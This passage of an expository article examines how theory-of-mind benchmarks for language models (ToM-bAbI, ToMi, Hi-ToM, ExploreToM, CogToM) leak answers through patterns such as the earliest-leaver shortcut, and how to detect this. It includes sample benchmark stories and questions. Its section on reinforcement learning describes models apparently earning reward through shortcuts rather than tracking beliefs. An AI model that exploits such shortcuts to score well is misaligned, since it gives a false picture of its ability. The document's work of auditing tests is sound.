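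This is true of every higher-order question about a one-chapter story without conversation. Hi-ToM stories have enough people and containers for the answers to vary, but answering a question never requires knowing more than one person's belief.

The shortcut also becomes easier as the questions get deeper. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters. The released generator chooses them by shuffling the five names and taking four, so the first person to leave the room is among them 80% of the time.

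A model could do well without even checking who left first among the people in the question. It could always answer with the object's location when the first of the five walked out. Sometimes this works even if the question doesn't name that person, because the object may not have moved between the first departure and the one that matters. The generator gives each character a 50% chance of moving the object and has the last one, if moving it, return it to its original container. From these rules one can calculate how often the lazy strategy is right:

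| Order of question | Question names the first person to leave | Lazy strategy is right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 44% |
| Second | 40% | 61% |
| Third | 60% | 78% |
| Fourth | 80% | 90% |

A strategy that ignores the question scores 90% on fourth-order questions, where the test is supposed to be hardest. It would also work in most of the longer stories without conversation, because the later chapters are usually about a different object.

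That strategy fails when characters lie, but a public claim creates another shortcut. Everybody hears the claim and knows the order in which people left, so everybody knows who believes it. In the pear story, the answer is the drawer whenever the last person named in the question is Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin, however many names come before. These questions make up 60% of the possible questions at each order above zero.

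The paper's sample prompt has a fourth-order question of this kind: "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is?" Charlotte has publicly claimed that the carrot is in a green envelope. William left before her, so he believes her claim, and the others all know he does. The green envelope is the answer to both this question and "Where does William think the carrot is?"

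### What models scored in 2023

He and colleagues tested four models that are long out of date. Averaged over two prompt styles, GPT-4 answered 59% of the questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude-instant got 46%, the open model Guanaco 32%, and GPT-3.5-turbo, the smaller OpenAI model of the time, 31.5%.

Joint accuracy fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at order four. Some decline is inevitable with this score, but GPT-4's ordinary accuracy also dropped steeply, from almost 100% at order zero to as low as just over 20% at order four. GPT-4 was evidently not using the lazy strategy, which would have made the deeper questions easier.

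GPT-4 often gave the same answer to questions of different orders. Its second-order answer matched its first-order answer 72.4% of the time, and its fourth-order answer did so 59.8% of the time. When He and colleagues read 300 step-by-step responses from the two OpenAI models, they found that the models tended to skip steps and answer a lower-order question instead.

The paper reports that only 30.9% of the correct second-order answers matched the first-order ones, which would make GPT-4's habit of repeating the first-order answer look like a serious mistake. That number is hard to reconcile with the design. In a one-chapter story without conversation, the person added by the second-order question leaves after the other person half the time. The added person has then seen everything the other person saw, so they must be right about what the other person believes. The two answers therefore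 agree in at least half of these stories, and in about two-thirds after allowing for characters who don't move the object. Unless the answers almost never agree in the other stories, 30.9% is too low. Repeating the first-order answer was probably a better guess than the paper suggests.

Conversation made the test harder. GPT-4 averaged 62% on stories without it and 56% on stories with it. The paper also shows GPT-4's joint accuracy falling at every order from first to fourth as the number of deceptive statements rises from zero to four. However, the released generator can fit four deceptive statements only into a three-chapter story, so part of the drop may come from story length.

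Longer stories generally lowered joint accuracy, according to the paper's appendix. One sentence in the main text states the opposite, but this looks like a slip. If the published stories followed the released code, the effect of length reflects how the models handled irrelevant text more than their ability to track extra beliefs.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score by less than two percentage points. He and colleagues thought that deceptive statements might be causing errors in the reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the written reasoning came too late to help, because the paper's sample prompt tells the model to think step by step but to give its answer before explaining it. The released scripts, however, ask for the analysis first.

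These comparisons also rest on few stories. The paper reports an average prompt length of 453.3 tokens (the units of text that a model reads) and a total of 543,968 tokens for each model, which implies 1,200 prompts. With two prompt styles and five questions per story, there would be 120 stories. If they are split evenly, each combination of length and conversation has 20 stories, so a single story changes a joint accuracy score by five percentage points. The fall from near perfect to near zero is much too large to be due to chance, but a difference of five or ten points between two story lengths could easily be.

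### A story that needs its third order

The earliest-leaver shortcut works because people leave and stay away. The second-order milk story of Nematzadeh and colleagues avoids it with only two characters and two containers, because Sally comes back and sees the milk in the pantry while Anne is out. Nobody then believes the milk is in the fridge, so "the fridge" doesn't answer any first-order question, only the question of where Anne thinks Sally thinks the milk is.

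The same idea extends to the third order. Ann, Ben, Cal and Dan are in a kitchen and can see a marble in a basket. Ann, Ben and Cal go out together. Dan, now alone, moves the marble to a box and goes home. Ann, Ben and Cal then come back in pairs:

| Event | Who sees the marble | Marble |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Ben, Cal, Dan | basket |
| Dan moves it | Dan | box |
| First visit | Ann, Ben | box |
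| Second visit | Ben, Cal | box |
| Third visit | Ann, Cal | box |

None of the visitors knows about the visit they missed. Ann, Ben and Cal all know that the marble is in the box, and each knows that the other two know, having visited with each of them. So the answer to every first- and second-order question about these three is the box. But the answer to "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Cal thinks the marble is?" is the basket. Ann wasn't there when Ben and Cal visited together, so as far as she knows, Ben has no reason to think that Cal has seen the marble in the box.

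The answer depends on every name in the question only if each person misses a later sighting that everyone else in the question shares. If someone doesn't miss such a sighting, the tester could delete their name without changing the answer. Each sighting can do this for only one person, because if two people miss it, neither has missed something that everyone else saw. A question of order $k$ therefore needs at least $k$ sightings after the last one that the whole group shared. For example, a fourth-order question needs at least four, each missed by a different person.

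The marble story has a smaller cast than Hi-ToM's and only two containers. It would make a poor test by itself, because a model could learn to say "basket" whenever a question names three different people. A matching story in which Ann, Ben and Cal make one last visit together would change the third-order answer to the box. More containers would also make a correct guess less likely.

A program can check the depth of any question before keeping it by deleting one or more names, computing the answer to each shorter question, and comparing those answers with the original answer. A fourth-order question with four different names has 14 shorter versions, plus the question of where the object really is. If any of these has the same answer as the original, a model could answer correctly without fourth-order reasoning. The carrot question fails this check because asking about William alone also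 gives the green envelope. Every higher-order question about a one-chapter Hi-ToM story without conversation fails too.

*EnactToM* (2026) applies a similar formal check to a different kind of test, in which AI agents have to cooperate in a simulated household with private information and limited communication. For each of its 300 tasks, the check verifies that the task is solvable and how many levels of reasoning about others' knowledge it requires.

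## Preventing patterns in the stories from giving the answer away

A generated story can have many characters, containers and events and still give away its answer through a pattern such as Hi-ToM's earliest-leaver shortcut. Before Hi-ToM, in 2019, Le and colleagues got a perfect score on the milk stories by Nematzadeh and colleagues with a few rules about word positions, then built ToMi to stop such rules from working.

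### Rules that ignore the characters

Le and colleagues call the milk stories ToM-bAbI. In the ToM-easy version, each story is a single episode about one object, while the other version, ToM, has several episodes before the question. Every episode follows one of three strict templates, for true belief, false belief and second-order false belief. Apart from the names, objects and places, the only variation is an irrelevant sentence, "Phone rang," which can appear anywhere. This makes the rule of always answering with the container in line 4 fail, but slightly better rules still work.

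With new names in its slots, the second-order template gives a story like this:

1. Omar entered the garage.
2. Lena entered the garage.
3. The drill is in the crate.
4. Lena exited the garage.
5. Omar moved the drill to the locker.
6. Omar exited the garage.
7. Lena entered the garage.

The rules by Le and colleagues use one keyword from the question and the positions of a few words in the story:

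| Question | Keyword | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "beginning" | first container named for the drill | crate |
| Reality | "really" | last container named for the drill | locker |
| First order, about Lena | "look" | last container named before the last "exited" | locker |
| Second order, about Omar and Lena | "think" | last container named before the first "exited" | crate |

All four answers are correct. If nobody exits after the sentence that introduces the object, both belief rules give the last container named, which is the correct answer for the true-belief template.

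Lena will look in the locker because she came back and saw the drill there. The rule also gives the locker, but only because Omar left after moving the drill. If he had stayed, the last "exited" would be Lena's and the rule would wrongly give the crate. ToM-bAbI has no story like that, so the rules scored 100% on both versions.

Neural networks could learn the same regularities. The three that Le and colleagues trained scored 100% on ToM-easy and between 90.7% and 94.9% on ToM. Nematzadeh and colleagues had already seen signs of the problem in 2018. When they inserted random sentences into the test stories but not the training stories, their best network's accuracy on ToM fell from 94.3% to 76.8%. In another experiment, they gave the two false-belief templates the same first-order answer, so the answer for one template was wrong. Memory networks, which had performed poorly on the correct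 answers, learned the incorrect set almost perfectly.

### How ToMi's generator works

ToM-bAbI has a separate generator for each type of story, and the differences between the generators show in the text. A story without the word "exited" must be a true-belief story, for example. ToMi uses one generator for everything and works out the type afterwards. The pseudocode that Le and colleagues published has these steps:

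1. Choose two rooms, an object, two containers and two characters. Decide at random which character plays Sally, who leaves, and which plays Anne, who moves the object. Decide separately who enters first.
2. Have both characters enter the same room, and say which container the object is in.
3. Choose a short or a long plot with equal probability. In the short plot, Sally leaves and Anne moves the object, in random order. The long plot has one move and two changes of room, also in random order. Sally leaves at the first change. At the second, she goes either back to the original room or into the other one. If that is the last event, Anne may leave just before it.
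4. Insert up to two sentences in which a third character comes or goes, and up to two in which somebody likes or hates an object or container.
5. Use the record of everyone's beliefs to find the story's type. Keep the story if the set still needs that type, and otherwise discard it.

The last step, called rejection sampling, discards a lot of stories. Under the pseudocode's probabilities, the plot of the drill story comes up once in 24 tries. Half the stories have the long plot, the move comes second in a third of those, Anne leaves in half of what remains, and Sally returns to the original room in half of that. If no other plot counts as second-order false belief, the program discards seven stories out of eight. This hardly matters, since a computer can write thousands of these stories very quickly.

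ToM-bAbI asked only one question about each story. ToMi asks six, covering both characters, which is enough to make the old rules fail. In one story from Le and colleagues, Carter and Abigail are on a porch with a potato in a green suitcase. Abigail leaves for the hall, and Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. The first-order rule ignores names, so for both characters it gives the suitcase, the last container named before "exited." That is right for Abigail but wrong for Carter, who moved the potato.

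### What the rules and the networks scored on ToMi

On ToMi, the rules averaged 77.5% on the separate questions and 36.5% in joint accuracy. The 77.5% is less impressive than it looks because two of the six questions are controls. If the rules answered every control question correctly, they answered about 66% of the belief questions correctly, compared with 50% for choosing between the two containers at random.

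The memory network averaged 77.2% but answered only 12.6% of the first-order false-belief questions and 17.3% of the second-order ones correctly. Those scores are far below chance, so the network was mostly giving the object's real location. The recurrent entity network, which keeps a running record of each person and thing in the story, did best, with 55.0% and 36.6%.

The memory network could still have a high average because false-belief questions are scarce. Le and colleagues balanced the story types but not the question types. When Sally misses the move, Anne still knows where the object is, so only one of the two first-order questions concerns a false belief. The paper's breakdown of the memory network's scores implies that false-belief questions make up about 20% of ToMi's first-order questions and 28% of its second-order ones.

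A two-rule program could exploit this without using any information about people, by answering the memory question with the first container and every other question with the present one. From those percentages, it would average about 84%, better than both the original rules and the memory network. A third network, the relation network, seems to have learned something close to this two-rule strategy. It averaged 86.0%, and on first-order questions it scored 96.4% when the belief was true and 10.4% when it was false. Joint accuracy only partly exposed this weakness, since the relation network still answered every question correctly in 57.4% of the stories.

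### Altered stories and new wording

By 2023, models trained on ToMi could do very well on it. Sclar and colleagues used two such models in their SymbolicToM paper. Textual Time Travel, a version of the recurrent entity network designed for theory of mind, scored 92.3%. Curie, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 98.5% after training on 6,000 ToMi examples.

Sclar and colleagues then wrote three sets of 100 stories that arrange ToMi's kinds of sentence in new ways. The first set puts two false-belief episodes in a row, with the same two people but different objects. The second has the same plot as the story of Ann, Ben and Cal. In the third, an object passes through four containers, and one of the two characters leaves while it is in the second container.

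| Altered stories | Textual Time Travel | Curie, trained on ToMi | Curie, not trained on ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two episodes | 49% | 51% | 37% |
| Three active characters | 65% | 68% | 39% |
| Four containers | 78% | 32% | 57% |

Even these scores may overstate the trained models' ability. The three-character set has only second-order questions, six per story, and the answer to four of them is the first container. A model that always named that container would score 67%, almost exactly what both trained models scored.

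Training on ToMi made Curie worse on the four-container stories. Under the witness rule, the answer to three of the four questions is the second container, but ToMi's answers are always the first container or the last. Curie may have learned to ignore the containers in between. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Textual Time Travel was also trained on ToMi and scored 78%.

In a separate test of wording, Sclar and colleagues had GPT-3 rephrase ToMi's template sentences and removed the bad paraphrases by hand. This left 21 ways to say that somebody entered a room, including "slithered into," and 18 ways to say that somebody moved an object. Textual Time Travel's average fell by 54 points. Curie lost 40 points on false-belief questions but lost little on the rest. Models with no ToMi training also did much worse on the paraphrases, so some of the loss probably came from harder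 language rather than memorized patterns.

### Rewarding correct answers also rewards shortcuts

Researchers now often train models on these tests by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its final answer is correct. A model that finds the answer through a pattern in the stories gets the same reward as one that tracks the characters' beliefs.

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model reached 84.5% on Hi-ToM after this kind of training, ahead of GPT-4o at 69%. Its training questions stopped at the third order, but it could also answer fourth-order ones. The model may have learned a general skill, but a shortcut that works at every order would produce the same result.

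Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a similar model on Hi-ToM and gave its accuracy at each order:

| Order of question | Before training, with step-by-step reasoning | After training on orders one to three |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Second | 48.3% | 77.5% |
| Third | 29.2% | 86.7% |
| Fourth | 34.2% | 94.2% |

After training, the deepest questions had become the easiest. This would be expected if the model were using the earliest-leaver shortcut, but very strange if it were working through nested beliefs. Sarangi and Salam also trained models on other combinations of tests and tried all seven trained models on OpenToM, a set of stories written by a language model. They scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model.

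In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) saw the same inverted results on Hi-ToM and looked for a cause. A single rule, based on where the object was when a particular character left, scored 95% overall and 99% on third- and fourth-order questions. They then checked eight theory-of-mind datasets and found shortcuts in four, including ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM. Questions that only require tracking who saw what were much more vulnerable than questions about intentions.

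The evidence on whether such data harms a model is mixed. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its score on ExploreToM rose from 62% to around 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to about 35%. Sclar and colleagues, who made ExploreToM, had earlier trained a different model on their data, and its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%. Hi-ToM is a poor way to settle the disagreement because it also has a shortcut, so a model's score could change without any change in how well it tracks beliefs.

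### Where the answer appears in the story

A model can benefit without a clever rule if the answers tend to appear in the same part of the story. In ToM-bAbI and ToMi, the answer is always one of the last two containers or one of the only two in the story. He and colleagues wanted a more even spread in Hi-ToM, and report that 28.7% of the correct answers appear in the first quarter of the story, 27.2% in the second, 18.8% in the third and 25.3% in the last.

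This helped the researchers notice that, in three-chapter stories, GPT-4 did better when the answer was the first or last container mentioned than when it was one in the middle. Claude-instant showed a similar pattern. The researchers think the models were overlooking events in the middle of long stories. A test with two containers can't reveal this weakness because neither container is in the middle.

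Answers can be evenly spread over a whole test set and still follow a pattern within part of it. In Hi-ToM's stories without conversation, for example, the container that held the object at the first departure is the answer far more often for fourth-order questions than for first-order ones. Combining all the orders, along with the stories that include lies, makes the answers look evenly spread. Counting the answers separately for each order and each kind of story would have made the problem much easier to see.

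### Why random events are not enough

Letting events happen at random avoids strict templates, but it produces few useful tests. Sclar and colleagues measured this for ExploreToM and found that most random stories don't test anything about beliefs.

They call a question interesting if its answer depends on which person it is about. Suppose Anne saw somebody salt an apple and Beth didn't. "Does Anne know that the apple is salted?" is interesting because the answer would be different for Beth. Nadgir and colleagues' program gives priority to similar questions when selecting which ones to keep.

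Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 random story structures in which people could enter a room, leave it or move an object. The stories had two to four people, two to four moves and at most ten events. According to the paper's main text, at least 78% of the stories had no interesting questions at either first or second order, and 91–95% of the individual questions were uninteresting.

The tables in the appendix give slightly different numbers. In them, 69% to 87% of stories have no interesting questions, depending on the numbers of people and moves, and 88% to 91% of questions are uninteresting. The 91–95% in the main text matches a different measurement, the share of questions whose answer is the true state of the world. By either account, at least two-thirds of the stories and nearly nine-tenths of the questions could not test whether a model can distinguish between different people's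 beliefs.

For two people's beliefs to differ, several events have to happen in the right order. Somebody has to know where the object is, leave, and stay away while another person moves it. Stories with more people and more moves are more likely to include this sequence. With two people and two moves, 13% of the stories had at least one interesting question, and with four of each, 31.5% did. But adding people also adds questions about people who missed nothing, so the share of questions that were interesting stayed between 9% and 12%.

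Keeping only interesting questions removes much of this waste but doesn't remove shortcuts. In a false-belief milk story, "Where will Sally look?" is interesting because Anne would look somewhere else, but it can still be answered correctly with the rules by Le and colleagues. "Where will Anne look?" is also interesting in that story, even though it isn't about a false belief, and a model can answer it by reporting where the milk is.

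### How to check a new test

Start by writing programs that try to answer the questions without tracking beliefs. Each of these rules works on at least part of an existing test:

| Rule | Where it works |
|---|---|
| Name the object's present container | most belief questions in ToMi |
| Name the object's first container | two-thirds of the questions in the altered three-character stories |
| Name the last container before the first or last exit | ToM-bAbI |
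| Name the container at the first departure | higher-order Hi-ToM questions without conversation |
| Name the container in a public claim | many Hi-ToM questions with conversation |

A language model can suggest more shortcuts to test. Zhong and colleagues show a model a small sample of items, ask it for possible shortcuts, turn each suggestion into a program and run it on items outside the sample. They compare its accuracy with that of random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. A rule counts as a shortcut if it beats that baseline by at least 20 percentage points and the difference is statistically significant. They repeat the search three times. By their estimate, language models find about 80% of simple shortcuts, so the designer should still check the generator's code for others. Each rule also needs a separate score for each order of question, because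 a rule that works only on fourth-order questions may look harmless in the overall average.

The next check is to give a model the questions and answer options without the stories, in which case it should do no better than chance. Le and colleagues note that in earlier tests about pictures, systems that relied only on the answer options had done surprisingly well. Zhong and colleagues also check whether superficial features, such as the length of an option or its overlap with the story's wording, are associated with being correct. They score each feature from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association) and flag a dataset if the average is 0.15 or more. It is safer to check the highest score as well, because if one feature out of ten scored 0.9 and the others scored zero, the average would be only 0.09.

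Then put the stories back and delete the names from the questions. The generator can calculate the best possible score on this version, because a solver that knew everyone's beliefs but not whom the question was about could only give the most common answer. For questions of order $k$, that score is

$$C_k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max_{c}\frac{|\{q\in Q_{s,k}:a_q=c\}|}{|Q_{s,k}|}$$

where $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_{s,k}$ is the set of order-$k$ questions about story $s$, $a_q$ is the correct answer to question $q$, and $c$ is a container. In the story of Ann, Ben and Cal, the first-order answers are all different, so $C_1$ is 33%. The basket is the answer to four of the six second-order questions and ten of the twelve third-order ones, so $C_2$ is 67% and $C_3$ is 83%. Without some selection, the deeper questions depend less on the names. Keeping one second-order question with the answer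 "basket" and one with the answer "box" would bring $C_2$ down to 50%.

Designers also need to balance the answers by question type, position in the story and order of belief. Experience with ToMi suggests applying rejection sampling to questions as well as stories. Complete balance is impossible, because the answer to a first-order true-belief question is always the object's present container. But a designer can include equal numbers of true and false beliefs at each order, and can spread the false-belief answers evenly between the first container and the middle ones, which takes at least three containers. It also helps if the object sometimes ends up back where it started, so that the first container isn't always an outdated location.

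If a shortcut remains after all this, it is worth checking whether models use it by comparing their accuracy on items where the shortcut gives the right answer with their accuracy on items where it gives a wrong one. A model that depends on the shortcut will do much worse on the items where it gives a wrong answer. If a model has trained on stories from the same generator, the test should also include new plots and new wording, as Sclar and colleagues did with ToMi. Yi and colleagues suggest varying what a verb does from story to story. For example, entering a room might reveal what is in the containers in some stories but not in others, as long as each story states its rule.

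## Adding kinds of events and searching for hard stories

Shortcuts are more likely to work when stories are alike, so designers try to vary the stories. They can change the names and objects, the sequence of events, or the kinds of mental state tested.

### New names, new events, new mental states

New names are the cheapest kind of variety. Compare these two stories:

- Ruth puts a key in a drawer and leaves. Sam moves the key to a bag.
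- Priya puts a violin in a locker and leaves. Omar moves the violin to a van.

The second story is the first with different names, containers and a different object. The belief tracker makes the same updates in both, and the same reasoning predicts that Ruth will look in the drawer and Priya in the locker. The shortcut of naming the first container also gives the right answer in both. With lists of 40 names, 20 objects and 12 containers, a program could write more than four million versions of this story that all require the same reasoning. New names can still stop a model from giving a memorized answer.

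A new sequence of events can change the reasoning. If Sam phones Ruth and tells her about the move, Ruth will look in the bag instead of the drawer. Asking whether Ruth is annoyed with Sam involves a different kind of mental state, and we can't answer it from a record of who saw what.

### What can happen in an ExploreToM story

ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, has more kinds of action than ToMi or Hi-ToM and allows them in any order that meets their preconditions:

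| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Enter or leave a room | Beth leaves the kitchen |
| Move an object to another container | Beth moves the apple to the drawer |
| Take an object to another room | Beth takes the apple to the pantry |
| Change an object's state | Beth salts the apple |
| Pass on news, privately or to the whole room | Beth tells Anne where the apple is |
| Chat about a topic, privately or to the whole room | Beth and Anne discuss a wedding |

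A programmer has to write separate belief updates by hand for each action. In one story from Sclar and colleagues, Alexander puts a map in a cardboard tube and privately tells Leslie, who privately tells Peyton. After the first message, Leslie knows where the map is, and Alexander knows that Leslie knows. After the second, Peyton knows too, but Alexander has no reason to think so. Taking an object to another room requires different updates, because people in one room may see it go and people in the other may see it arrive.

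Writing separate updates by hand for every action would limit the stories to a few actions, but many real-world actions affect beliefs in the same way. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change something that anyone looking at the apple can see. Poisoning an apple leaves nothing to see, so people who weren't there have no reason to think anything has changed. The same is true of moving the apple from a drawer to a fridge. The programmer can write one set of updates for each group of actions and have a language model suggest particular actions that suit the story. Swapping actions within a group only changes the words, though, because the reasoning is the same whether Beth peels the apple or dips it in chocolate.

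The language model also generates the characters, rooms, object, containers and topics together, so that they make sense as a set. ToMi chooses objects and containers separately, so it can put an apple in a bottle.

Some events don't fit this scheme because nobody causes them. *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nickel, Schrewe and Flek, 2024) uses handwritten stories with ten kinds of complication. In one, Charlie buys a box of green mangos, which will turn red in a few days. Charlie's later belief about their color depends on whether Charlie knows that mangos ripen, so recording who witnessed each event isn't enough to determine it. Automatic changes like this were the hardest complication for all four models tested, which answered between 39% and 54% of the questions correctly. Guessing between the two plausible answers would give 50%. Judging from the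 scores, there were only five such stories, and the models are now old, but the example shows a kind of event that ExploreToM leaves out.

### Secret watchers and distracted witnesses

ExploreToM can also modify an action by changing who notices it. Somebody may watch in secret, perhaps through a security camera, or be in the room but miss the action while looking at a phone. Suppose Charles salts an apple in front of Beth. The answers to two questions depend on what Anne is doing:

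| Anne is | Does Anne know the apple is salted? | Does Beth think Anne knows? |
|---|---|---|
| in the room and watching | yes | yes |
| watching in secret | yes | no |
| in the room but distracted | no | yes |
| somewhere else | no | no |

Without the modifiers, only the first and last rows are possible, so a model can answer the second question by answering the first. The modifiers add the two middle rows, which make the second-order question a separate test.

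The designer still has to decide what a secret watcher learns. In another printed story, Charlotte paints gold designs on a vase and then glues diamonds to it. Addison secretly watches the gluing "and only this action." But anyone watching the gluing would presumably notice the gold paint too. People could therefore dispute the correct answer to "Does Addison think the vase is painted?", however carefully the programmer wrote the update.

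### Searching for stories a model gets wrong

Adding kinds of events also makes more dull stories possible, and most random stories don't test beliefs. ExploreToM therefore builds each story a few actions at a time, using the tested model's answers to decide which partial story to continue.

The method is A* search, a standard algorithm for finding routes. Each partial story is like a place on a map, and adding more actions is like traveling to the next place. The program gives each partial story $s$ a score and continues the one with the lowest:

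$$f(s)=g(s)+h(s), \qquad h(s)=\alpha\left(1-\frac{m}{P}\right)$$

The cost $g(s)$ is the target model's accuracy on questions about the story so far. The heuristic $h(s)$ estimates how likely the story is to eventually meet the designer's conditions, such as a certain number of people or moves. The program calculates it by generating $P$ random continuations and counting the number, $m$, that meet the conditions. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much weight this estimate gets. Sclar and colleagues used $\alpha=0.1$ and $P=50$, and added three actions at a time.

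Here is one step with invented numbers. The designer wants exactly three people and exactly two moves of the apple. So far, Anne has entered the kitchen and moved the apple to the fridge, and Beth has come in. The program considers three ways to go on:

- A: Charles enters, Beth leaves, and Beth comes back.
- B: Charles enters, Beth leaves, and Anne moves the apple to a drawer.
- C: Beth leaves, and Anne moves the apple to a drawer and then to a box.

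| | Model's correct answers | $g$ | Continuations that meet the conditions | $h$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 20 | 0.75 | 20 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 30 of 50 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| C | 9 of 20 | 0.45 | 0 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The program continues with B. The model does slightly worse on C, but C already has three moves, so no continuation of it can meet the designer's conditions. Since $h$ can't exceed 0.1, it only affects the choice between stories of similar difficulty. If the model had scored 35% on C, then $f$ would have been 0.45 and the program would have continued with C, which it could never use.

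To make that less likely, the program starts with the continuations closest to meeting the conditions and evaluates only a limited number of them. The limit also saves money, since every evaluation means asking the model a set of questions.

A* can guarantee finding the shortest route partly because the distance traveled can only grow as the route is extended. ExploreToM finds hard stories but may miss the hardest, because a model's accuracy can go up or down as a story gets longer and because the search skips many continuations.

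### What the search gains

A simpler method is to generate many stories and keep the ones the model does worst on. Sclar and colleagues compared this method with the search, using Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. They used 81 combinations of actions and conditions, and allowed each method 2,500 accuracy evaluations to produce 50 stories. The model's accuracy was two percentage points lower on the stories from the search, which were also 1.6 actions shorter on average.

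Two points is a small gain for the extra programming. The shorter stories may be a bigger benefit, because they give a reader less to check and contain less irrelevant text that could confuse a model. But both methods select for stories that models fail, so comparing them doesn't show how much harder the chosen stories are than ordinary ones.

The main experiment ran the search separately against Llama, GPT-4o and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. It used nine sets of allowed actions, each with and without the secret watchers and distracted witnesses. Adding the watchers and witnesses lowered GPT-4o's score in seven of the nine sets, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. Adding more actions to a story generally made it harder or made no difference. Adding people didn't make it harder, perhaps because some of them then had little to do.

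GPT-4o's scores on first-order questions ranged from 9% to 77%, depending on the actions allowed. The highest score came from stories built around private conversations, where the questions ask whether somebody knows about a topic, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Questions about an object's state also have yes-or-no answers, yet Mixtral scored only 3% on stories built around changes of state, and 1% with the modifiers. Random guessing would almost never score that low, so the search probably found a consistent pattern in Mixtral's answers and selected stories where that pattern gave the wrong answer.

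### How GPT-4o scored both 9% and 61%

The abstract reports that GPT-4o's accuracy was "as low as" 9%. That is its lowest of 18 scores and comes from 90 stories in which people moved objects between containers and between rooms. The 18 scores average 38%. GPT-4o scored 61% on a random sample of 1,000 belief questions from all the stories built to be hard for it.

The sample includes second-order questions, and the other scores don't. GPT-4o therefore seems to have done better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The search probably caused this, because it used only first-order questions to calculate $g$ and so looked for stories in which those answers were wrong. Differences in the mix of questions may also have contributed.

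A model's score on items selected because it did badly on them can be low even when the selection reveals nothing about the model. For example, a program that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a true accuracy of 50%. If we give it 50 stories with ten questions each and keep only its worst story, it will on average have answered about 16% of that story's questions correctly. If it answers the same questions again, its expected score is 50%.

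A language model's mistakes are less random, so many of them would recur. The chosen stories can reveal real weaknesses, but they don't show how common those weaknesses are among the stories the generator can produce. The 61% isn't GPT-4o's general accuracy either, because it comes from stories the search selected. A designer who wants to measure general accuracy should set aside a random sample of stories before the search begins and report the model's score on those as well.

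Selection also distorts comparisons between models, as the scores on the random samples show:

| Stories built against | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

GPT-4o beats Llama by 11 points on the stories chosen to be hard for Llama, but by only one point on those chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The stories chosen to be hard for Mixtral give a fairer comparison of the two, and the gap on those is six points. Every model does worst on the stories chosen to be hard for it, but those stories are also difficult for the other models.

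The 9% also probably has little to do with beliefs. An appendix separates interesting questions, whose answers depend on which person they are about, from the rest. In the set of actions that produced the 9%, GPT-4o answered 58% of the interesting questions correctly and 9% of the others. A quarter of the questions were interesting, so its combined score should have been about 21%, which is inconsistent with the reported 9%. Whichever result is right, GPT-4o failed mostly on questions to which everyone in the story would give the same answer. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble tracking facts, which they must do before they can track beliefs. A designer who wants stories that are hard because of the beliefs could count only interesting questions in $g$.

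Some of the failures do concern beliefs. In one story, Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet while David is there. David leaves, then Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. GPT-4o answered that Sarah would look in the filing cabinet, although she had never left the room. The model may have been following the usual pattern of these stories, in which the person who puts the object away misses the move.

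GPT-4o's scores date from December 2024, and newer models are much better at simple false-belief questions. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 gave the correct container a probability of about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. A fixed set of stories can become too easy as models improve, but a designer can rerun ExploreToM's search against a newer model.

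### Predicting difficulty without asking the model

Repeatedly questioning a large model is slow. *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that step with six small language models that judge a story's features. The small models learned from 10,000 stories that a larger model had rated, and they cut the time to evaluate a story from about 14 seconds to under 50 milliseconds. A generator trained by reinforcement learning then chooses actions that receive high ratings. It can use lies, one-way mirrors and double bluffs, and it tracks beliefs up to the fourth order.

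In the rating, 40% of the weight is for a conflict between what a character believes and what that character thinks somebody else believes. Depth counts for 30%, and deception, communication and relevant changes over time make up the rest. The ordinary Sally–Anne story already has this conflict, since Anne knows the marble is in the box and thinks Sally believes it is in the basket.

A rating of this kind measures how complicated a story looks, not whether the target model gets the answers wrong. A complicated story can still contain a shortcut, as Hi-ToM's stories with public lies do. Srishty and colleagues tried four learning algorithms, and the average difficulty rating for each was between 0.515 and 0.519. They chose the algorithm with the lowest average because it was fast and stable.

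### Forty-six kinds of test

ExploreToM's questions cover only where objects are, what state they are in, and who knows about a change or topic, however hard the story is. Sclar and colleagues left out emotions and desires, partly because questions about beliefs and knowledge have clear answers in any culture.

Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) aimed for breadth instead in *CogToM*. Its 8,513 questions, in Chinese and English, are based on 46 kinds of task, most of them from psychology. Only six kinds are purely about belief. Others involve working out what a hint means, whether somebody is hiding an emotion, what a person wants when their tastes differ from one's own, or how an object looks from another position.

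The team adapted or wrote a few examples of each task, then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate many more from them. After people checked these, each task had between 54 and 130 sets of questions.

There is no belief tracker, because no simple rule can determine why somebody feels uncomfortable. In one item, Xiaomei wins a singing competition but lowers her head and grips the hem of her clothes. The stored answer is that she fears a good friend will be jealous or disappointed. Another option is that she thinks the prize isn't good enough, which some readers might find equally plausible.

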